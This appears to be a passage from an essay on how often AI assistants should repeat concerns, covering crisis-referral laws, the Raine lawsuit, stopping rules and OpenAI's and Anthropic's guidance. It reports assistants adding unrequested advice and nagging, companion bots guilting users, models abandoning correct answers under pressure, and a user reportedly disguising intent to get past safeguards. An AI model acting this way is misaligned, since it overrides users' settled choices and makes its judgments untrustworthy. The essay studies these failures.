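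The new laws could also help researchers compare reminder schedules. From January 2027, operators must remind minors every hour in Washington and every three hours in neighbouring Oregon. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states before and after that date and look for differences. The comparison would be rough because the states differ in other ways and Washington's law also bans several tactics for keeping minors engaged. It would fail if companies adopted the hourly reminder everywhere for convenience, which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks some may do.

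### Referrals to crisis lines

New York and California also require operators to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. This is often the 988 lifeline, which people can call or text. Unlike a three-hour reminder, a referral responds to something the person has written. The first referral may tell them about help they didn't know was available, and it does little harm if they don't need it.

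The statutes are less clear about what should happen after the first referral. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, an operator can satisfy a simple detection rule by sending the same referral each time. Oregon's law, in the version on the Oregon Legislature's site, also requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the companion "provides additional intervention" for a user who still expresses such thoughts after a referral. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define this intervention, so operators can't be sure whether another list of resources would be enough.

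California and Oregon also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts may show how often people turn to chatbots in distress, but they are a poor measure of whether the chatbots helped. A total of 100 could mean that 100 people received one referral each or, much more worryingly, that one person received the same referral 100 times. Regulators could tell these cases apart if operators also reported how many people received more than one referral, and how the response changed. According to the law firm Miller Nash, Oregon goes partway by requiring operators to describe how clinical best practices shape what they do when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts.

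### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI replied in a November 2025 court filing that Raine's death was a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

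The family disputes that account and doesn't accept that the referrals were adequate. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused Raine of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get past the safeguards. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model Raine used, despite concerns about its flattery and safety. These are both sides' arguments in a lawsuit, not court findings.

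The number of referrals isn't enough to choose between them. It doesn't show whether the referrals responded to what he had written, or what else those replies contained, which matters because a referral can't make up for harmful content in the same conversation.

OpenAI cites the figure as evidence that ChatGPT kept directing him to help. But if the figure is right, ChatGPT also responded to signs of distress more than 100 times, and the earlier referrals had not ended the danger. That pattern was a reason to respond differently well before the hundredth referral.

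*OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (MLex, 2025) reports that, in the same filing, OpenAI said Raine told ChatGPT in the days and weeks before his death that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If so, by his own account he had already tried to follow the advice to talk to someone he trusted, and repeating it would not have addressed what he was saying. He might have needed help with what had happened when he reached out, or with finding someone else.

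### When the same referral stops helping

People can fail to act on a referral for many reasons. One person may think their situation isn't serious enough for a crisis line, another may be afraid that the police will come, and a third may have called last week and hung up after a long wait. All three already have the number and each needs a different response from the assistant, but any of them could still be in danger.

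Suppose a user tells an assistant that they called a crisis line the night before but couldn't bring themselves to speak. If the assistant repeats its earlier referral, it has in effect ignored the message. It could show the same concern by acknowledging that they tried, asking whether they are safe right now, and suggesting that they text the line instead. If they mention a sister who lives nearby, it could offer to help them write to her.

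Asking about immediate safety is basic clinical practice, and chatbots have not always done it. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* gave therapists and chatbots a scenario about a person at risk of suicide. It found significant gaps in the chatbots' crisis management, including a lack of risk assessment, and therapists thought that generic advice might leave people feeling misunderstood. Newer models may well do better, but the finding shows why checking only for a referral is a weak test of a chatbot's response.

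Operators can also keep the crisis line's details on the screen for the rest of the conversation, so the user can find them at any moment and the assistant doesn't need to repeat them in its next reply. Mentioning the line again still makes sense if the danger grows, or if the user returns on another day and may have forgotten it.

People who keep getting the same referral may also stop mentioning how they feel, because they conclude that honesty only brings up a script. The assistant then loses its best chance to notice that things have become worse. A doctor who stops reading alerts about drug interactions leaves the patient's record unchanged, but a person who stops confiding leaves the assistant without information it needs for its next response.

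### What a refusal settles when someone is in danger

Owen had good reason to drop the subject when Nora told him she had made up her mind about her job. A person in a suicidal crisis who writes "I don't want to call anyone" has refused one kind of help. The assistant should take that seriously, since pressing them to call may drive them away, but it doesn't have to act as if the danger were over.

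One reason is that such a refusal may not last. Suicidal feelings often rise and fall within hours, so what someone says at midnight can be poor evidence of what they will want in the morning. Another reason is that a mistake can't be undone, whereas Nora could look for another job.

Pressing a user until they agree to seek help is least useful in a crisis, even though the high stakes would do most to excuse it. A tired "fine" is enough from a drunk driver who then hands over the keys, but an assistant can't take anything out of the user's hands. A user who types "fine, I'll call" to end the subject may not call, and the assistant would have no way of knowing.

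A person's refusal can be reliable even when the danger is grave. A man might describe chest pain but refuse to go to hospital because he can't afford an ambulance. He has understood the warning and given a reason. The assistant could respond to that reason by asking whether someone can drive him and by helping him find out what care would cost. If he then writes that the pain has spread to his arm, his situation has materially changed, and the assistant should urge him again to get emergency help.

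False alarms call for more restraint. A woman writing about her brother's suicide might trigger a referral with almost every message, even after explaining that she is grieving and isn't thinking of harming herself. Her explanation can't rule out all risk, because bereaved people can be in danger too, but the assistant should give it a lot of weight. Unless there is a new sign of danger, the assistant should talk with her about her brother and leave the crisis number on the screen.

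The most forceful alternative to another referral is to involve someone else. China's Article 13 requires providers that find clear signs of suicidal action to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must request that person's details at registration. Contacting that person resembles the last step of the two-challenge rule, when a nurse goes to a supervisor. An unsuccessful Virginia bill would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bill raised serious concerns about privacy and users' safety.

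Those concerns are reasonable. A system that contacts a family because it misread a joke or a passage of fiction will frighten them for nothing, and a teenager may be in distress because of the parent it contacts. People may also say less if they know the chatbot might report them. But when the danger is clear and immediate, a person nearby can help in ways that a message on a screen can't.

An operator can reduce the conflict by asking users in advance, while they are well, whom to contact and under what circumstances. The user would then have agreed to any call made to that person. Users who choose nobody would still need other help in an emergency, such as a trained staff member who joins the conversation and can ask what the earlier referrals missed.

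## Rules for when an assistant should stop asking

A general-purpose assistant may help one person with a resignation letter, another with a payroll program and a third through a suicidal crisis. Its stopping rule has to work in all of these conversations. The table compares the main cases of repeated messages on five questions. The last column gives the harm the message might have prevented if the person was making a mistake.

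| Repeated message | Had the person made a settled choice? | Was there a material change? | Whose interest did it serve? | What did refusing again cost? | How grave and reversible was the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner after a refusal | Usually | Rarely | The website's | A click or several on each visit | None to the visitor |
| Instagram's notification box | Yes | No | Instagram's | A few seconds, with no way to refuse for good | Trivial |
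| Companion chatbot's plea to stay | Yes | No | The company's | Guilt, or feeling rude | None |
| Drug alert that a doctor has overridden | Usually | Rarely | The patient's | A click and some attention | Sometimes grave and permanent, for the patient |
| Second vaccine recommendation | Often not | Sometimes, if the doctor adds a new fact | The child's | Disagreeing with a doctor face to face | Unlikely but grave, for the child |
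| Contraceptive that a patient has turned down | Yes | No | The patient's, as the clinician saw it | An argument, or leaving without care | Serious, but so are some side effects |
| Claude's bedtime advice to Ines | Yes | No | Ines's | A reply in the middle of her work | Tiredness and mistakes, mostly reversible |
| Reminder that a chatbot isn't human | It asks for no choice | No | The user's, as lawmakers saw it | Nothing | Disputed |
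| Crisis referral | Often not for long | Sometimes | The user's | Turning down help while in distress | Death |
| Question about rent in the resignation example | Yes | No | The user's | One more reply | Months of income, partly recoverable |

The companies' requests are easy to judge, because the person had already answered, nothing had changed, and the request didn't protect them from anything. But seven of the ten messages were meant to help the listener or someone in their care, and people resented several of those too, so a rule that allowed every well-meant message would permit a lot of nagging.

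Repeating a message has worked best for vaccination. Many of the parents who received repeated messages were only hesitant, which would fit the idea that a second message mainly helps people who haven't decided, though the evidence is weak.

### Five candidate rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit, such as one question and one repeat. It works well against a company that would otherwise ask forever. Android already limits permission requests this way, and the same limit on Instagram's own box would have ended Marta's trouble within about a week. Checking whether an assistant followed the rule raises the "same purpose" problem again, because someone has to decide whether income and rent are one subject or two. After that, anyone can count the questions.

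But suppose the assistant with the resignation letter has used up its two questions when the user uploads the contract with the repayment clause. The rule now forbids it to mention the fact the user most needs. A maximum can also turn into a quota, so that an assistant that may ask twice always does. (The two-challenge rule sets a minimum for hospital staff who might otherwise say too little, so it is no guide to the maximum.)

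A waiting period suits requests that would otherwise recur daily about something that changes slowly, which is why regulators use it for cookie banners. In a conversation, the right length is hard to choose. Claude's night-time messages to Ines came an hour apart, so a one-hour wait would have allowed them all. A one-day wait would have stopped them, but it might also have stopped the three o'clock warning about the command that would erase the real pay records, if the rule treated both as warnings about mistakes made when tired.

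Under a material-change rule, the assistant may return to a settled choice only when it has new facts or the plan has changed. This works for Ines all night, because it blocks the advice at two and three o'clock but allows the warning about the command. It fails for someone in a suicidal crisis who has refused to call anyone. Ten minutes later, the assistant may have no new facts and the plan may be the same, but it should still ask whether they are safe, because their feelings may have changed without their mentioning it.

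The rule also has a loophole, since an assistant that can search the web will find something new about the job market every day. One way to close it is to count a fact only if it bears on the reason the user gave. If a user says "I have savings for five months", the assistant should mention a tax bill that will use up two months of those savings. Even a new survey of employers' confidence doesn't affect that reason much.

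Allowing more repeats when the harm is graver makes sense for the nurse who plans to leave a night ward unstaffed, because another warning may protect her patients. It makes less sense for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, knowing that she may die. She has probably thought about it for years, so a fifth request to reconsider is no more likely than the second to show her anything new, and she has to defend her faith while she is ill. The severity of the harm makes a change of mind more valuable without making it more likely. Severity is also easy to exaggerate. An assistant could reason from a resignation to missed rent to eviction, and end up treating every career move as an emergency.

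Users could instead set the limit themselves. Ines could tell Claude not to mention sleep until half past five, much as doctors chose "Remind me next visit" for an alert. This rule fits individual preferences better than any other, but people can't foresee every situation when they set a limit. Someone who is tired of caveats might tell an assistant never to mention their health, then six months later describe chest pain while asking for help with a spreadsheet. Few people would want the assistant to obey the instruction then. Most users will also never set a limit, so the assistant still needs a default.

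### An illustrative model

A fixed number ignores new facts, and a scale of harm ignores how likely the person is to change their mind. A simple model can weigh both. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An assistant should ask for the nth time only if

p × B > q × L + c

where p is the chance that asking leads to a change the person would endorse, and B is the benefit of that change. On the other side, q is the chance of attrition, L is the loss when it happens, and c is the cost in attention and trust. Damgaard and Gravert's formula for charity reminders also compared a benefit with an annoyance, but it had no term for people who give in against their own judgment.

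Suppose that B is 100 and L is 60. The value of p falls with each attempt because most people who can learn something from the question do so the first time, while q and c rise as the person gets tired and trusts the assistant less.

| Attempt | p | q | c | p × B | q × L + c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2 | 30 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
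| Third | 0.02 | 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 12 | No |

If 1,000 users heard the third question, 20 would make a change they endorse and 100 would give in. A company that counted only changed plans would see 120, not far below the 150 from the second question. But users giving in would account for a third of the changes after the second question and five sixths after the third.

The second row averages over people who should get different treatment. If a user never reacted to the first question, p might still be 0.25, and asking again is worthwhile (25 against 7). If the user replied that they have a year's savings, p might be only 0.02, and asking again is not worthwhile (2 against 7). So in this model the user's answer can matter more than the number of attempts. The repayment clause could likewise raise p back to 0.30 on the third attempt, making that attempt worthwhile (30 against 12).

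With B at 1,000, the third question passes even without a new fact, by 20 to 12. This assumes that wearing someone down does no more harm than before, but in high-stakes decisions it often does much more. A patient who gives in and accepts a contraceptive implant may be ill for months. At the same B, the third question fails again once L exceeds 140. Grave harm is therefore a reason to keep asking only when the person asking has good grounds for knowing which choice is dangerous.

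Designers would need real values for p and q, and they shouldn't get them by asking the assistant. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, cites earlier evidence that language models are badly overconfident when they report how sure they are, so an assistant convinced that a user is making a mistake would probably overestimate its chance of helping.

A trial like the one described for Claude's bedtime advice would give better estimates. If users who heard a second question made more changes than users who heard only one, the extra changes they endorsed would give an estimate of p. The extra changes they regretted would give only a rough estimate of q, because people can regret a decision they made for good reasons.

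### Whether attrition belongs in the calculation

In the high-stakes version, 20 users gain 1,000 each, 100 users lose 60 each, and all 1,000 lose 6 each in attention and trust. The total is 20,000 − 6,000 − 6,000 = 8,000 in favour of asking. A critic could accept every number and still object that the 100 people who gave in aren't the 20 who benefited. Each of the 100 lost a decision that was theirs to make, and a stranger's gain doesn't make up for that. On this view, wearing users down should be off limits, as lying is. Most people wouldn't let a doctor lie to 100 patients to help 20 others.

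The strictest version of this view, which allows no risk of attrition, would forbid every question, because even the first wears down one user in a hundred. A more practical version forbids any question that is more likely to cause attrition than a change the person would endorse. It allows the first two questions in the table and rules out the third, however large B is.

That version of the rule is still hard to accept in an emergency. Suppose the man with chest pain has refused to go to hospital, and another appeal has a 5 percent chance of convincing him and a 10 percent chance of wearing him down until he goes. Under the rule, the assistant would stop asking and he would stay at home, although going might save his life even if he went only to end the argument.

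A defender of the model can point out that it never counts attrition as a gain. In the high-stakes version, the third question would be worth asking even if nobody ever got tired (20 against 6). Owen's question on Thursday was different because his only remaining hope was Nora's tiredness. Designers could test for this by asking whether a message would still be worth sending to someone who could not be worn down. The test identifies an assistant that relies on attrition, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, since the 100 users have given in regardless of what the assistant was relying on.

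An assistant can often avoid the conflict by being less likely to wear the user down. For example, it can write the letter and put a one-line warning underneath, so the user has no question to answer. Where a conflict remains and the user bears most of the risk, the critic seems to have the better case. A user who has understood the danger can usually come back for help, and is more likely to do so if the assistant left them alone.

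### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who is "SO OVER" their job, wants to quit tomorrow, and asks for a professional resignation letter. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income, says it wants to pause before drafting the letter, and offers some alternatives. OpenAI marks the reply that simply writes the letter as a violation.

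This question is better justified than a generic question about income because it draws on goals the user has stated. But the approved reply also withholds the letter, which pressures the user more than a note under a finished draft would.

The example ends before the user answers, but the general instruction covers a reply such as "I know, write it anyway." The assistant should raise its concern briefly and respectfully, and once the user understands it, "the assistant should respect the user's decision". OpenAI adds that such messages should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative", and that they are meant to restore a shared understanding between the user and the assistant, not to persuade.

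This instruction has the assistant stop once the user has understood, so it works much like a rule about settled choices. It doesn't explain how the assistant can tell that someone has understood, or what to do if they ignored the message. OpenAI's notes on the August 2026 update mention no change to this part, but OpenAI also made small edits it didn't describe.

Some users may be in no state to make a settled choice. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and doesn't look for flights. If this user said "I've decided," that would be weak evidence of a settled choice, but an assistant should need clear signs like these before it discounts what someone tells it.

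*Claude's Constitution* similarly lets Claude voice concerns but leaves decisions about risky personal ventures to the person concerned. In ordinary work, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. Askell and colleagues also list lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

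Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a maximum number of repeats or a waiting period for voicing a concern. Both leave this to the model's judgment, which is reasonable because a fixed number can easily be wrong. But models can also misjudge when to speak up. Claude's bedtime advice annoyed users in the same year that Anthropic published its text, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

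A more definite rule would at least be easier to enforce. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. If the rule were "don't raise a concern again after the user has answered it, unless something relevant has changed", a user could show that an assistant had broken it by pointing to two messages in the transcript, which is easier than proving that the assistant had been "persistent".

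### Falling silent without recanting

An assistant can stop raising a concern and still hold it. Suppose the user with the letter has decided to resign, and an hour later asks, "Honestly, do you think this is a mistake?" If the assistant still thinks so, it should say yes and explain why in a sentence or two. Because the user brought the subject up, answering doesn't count as raising the concern again, but the assistant shouldn't treat the question as an invitation to start a new round of questions.

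The distinction fits the way OpenAI ranks its instructions. Its advice on voicing concerns is only a "guideline", which a user can override implicitly, for instance through tone or context. Its rules against lying and sycophancy rank higher, and a user can override them only explicitly. "Just the letter, please" can therefore be enough to stop the assistant from asking about rent, but not to make it call the plan a good one.

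OpenAI treats it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A user who has heard and understood the worry about rent already has that information, so the assistant can stay silent about it without being dishonest. It should still mention the repayment clause, because the user doesn't know about it. Honesty and the rule about material change lead to the same result in both cases.

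One of OpenAI's examples shows how little an assistant needs to say. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the approved reply is that scientific consensus says otherwise, "but I'm not here to persuade you!" The assistant keeps its view and drops the argument. (The August update clarified how to handle false premises, so this example may have changed.)

An assistant that stops raising a concern should still do the work well. If the user asks for a budget for the six months after they resign, the assistant has to include the rent, because a budget without it would be wrong. It can put the figure in the table without adding another remark about whether resigning is wise.

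### Models that give in

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by abandoning a sound view because the user keeps objecting. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, using 216 multiple-choice questions about patients that GPT-4o had answered correctly. They told the model ten times, in the same words, that they disagreed and believed it was wrong.

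GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on 22.7 percent of the questions, or about 49 of them. On average, the first change came between the fourth and fifth rounds. By the tenth round, it was wrong on about 29 of these questions and had returned to the correct answer on the rest. When the researchers named a particular wrong answer instead, the model changed less often (16.0 percent), but nearly all of those changes lasted. None of the messages contained new information about the patient. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Zhu and colleagues didn't run the ten-round test on newer models.

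*Jagged Judges* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The researchers asked each model for verdicts, such as whether a message was toxic or whether an AI had written a text, and then challenged those verdicts for ten turns. Scripted challenges changed between 25 and 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. When another AI model wrote the challenges and adapted them to the conversation, between 62 and 91 percent changed.

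Where the researchers knew the right answer, 56 to 63 percent of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70 percent of those under adaptive pressure. This is roughly what one would expect if the pressure carried no useful information, since a model that starts out mostly right will usually make its verdict worse by changing it.

These rates may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of their datasets, scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, while adaptive challenges worked about as well as they had on the borderline items.

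In *Jagged Judges*, expressions of mild doubt, counterarguments and appeals to expert authority each left about 80 percent of verdicts unchanged, and repeating them after the second turn had very little further effect. But the adaptive challenges kept changing verdicts, and by the tenth turn only about half were unchanged. This fits the suspicion that rewording a concern wears people down more than repeating it does, but the study had no human comparison group.

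Making a model refuse to change its answers wouldn't solve the problem, because some corrections are valid. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a clinician's answer and explanation. The model switched to the right answer 93.5 percent of the time when it had been wrong and the explanation was valid, but it also switched to the wrong answer 31.2 percent of the time when it had been right and the explanation was a plausible fabrication. An assistant needs to be open to valid explanations, get better at spotting false ones, and give no weight to the repetition of an objection.

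An assistant should treat a user's repeated objections much as it should expect the user to treat its own repeated concerns, reconsidering only when there is a new reason. If the user with the letter answers the worry about rent by saying that their sister has offered them a room, the assistant should revise its assessment. If the user only says "you're wrong" five times, the assistant should stop arguing and keep its assessment.

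Developers who train an assistant not to nag could easily produce one that abandons its view, because both stop arguing when the user objects. To tell them apart, a tester could let the assistant raise a concern, dismiss it, send several irritated messages and then ask for the assistant's honest opinion. A good assistant would not mention the concern again until asked, and would then give its original assessment. The tester should repeat the test with a good counterargument among the irritated messages, to check that the assistant can also change its mind.

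An assistant should be tested under sustained pressure because it may change answers that stay consistent when nobody objects. When *Jagged Judges* merely repeated or reformatted a question, Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine models, changing 2 percent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure.

### Remembering a refusal

An assistant needs a record of a refusal to respect it, and it can lose that record within a single conversation. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know what was removed. If the system removes "I've decided, I have savings" but keeps the user's resignation letter, the remaining text shows that the user is about to give up their income but not that they have already answered the concern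 about money.

A user's refusal can also get lost when one program hands work to another. Suppose the assistant passes only the finished letter to a separate agent that sends email. That agent may then ask whether the user has thought about the rent. OpenAI requires every such agent to work within the limits that the user agreed with the first one, and to respect later changes. The assistant could pass on the refusal along with those limits.

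An assistant with selective memory can be worse than one with no memory. In OpenAI's resignation example, the assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home. If an assistant stores people's goals but, like many cookie banners, doesn't store their refusals, it collects more and more reasons to raise concerns and no reasons to stop.

A useful record would include why the assistant shouldn't mention money and when it could raise the subject again. It might read, "The user is resigning from their current job. They know about the rent and have five months' savings. Raise money again only if the savings or the plan changes." The assistant can then recognise the question about rent as a repeat and the repayment clause as new.

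The assistant should also keep its record of a refusal for as long as the user is carrying out the same decision. In an OpenAI example, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear about both sides of an issue. The assistant agrees to stop for the rest of the conversation, and tells the user to ask if they want the same in future ones. That limit works for a style of answer, but it is too short for a decision about a job, since the user may come back the next morning to polish the same letter. A permanent record would last too long, because "I've decided" in March doesn't settle whether to leave a different job in October.

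Some records of refusals, such as "doesn't want to talk about drinking" or "declined to call a crisis line", reveal a good deal about a person, who may not want a company to keep them. Users should be able to see, correct and delete such records. In a crisis, the record should also include the person's stated reason for refusing, so that the assistant can offer a different kind of help next time instead of treating the whole subject as closed.

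If someone deletes the record of their answer, the assistant will ask the question again. It could warn them of this when they delete it. Asking once more is then reasonable, because the assistant no longer has a record that they answered.
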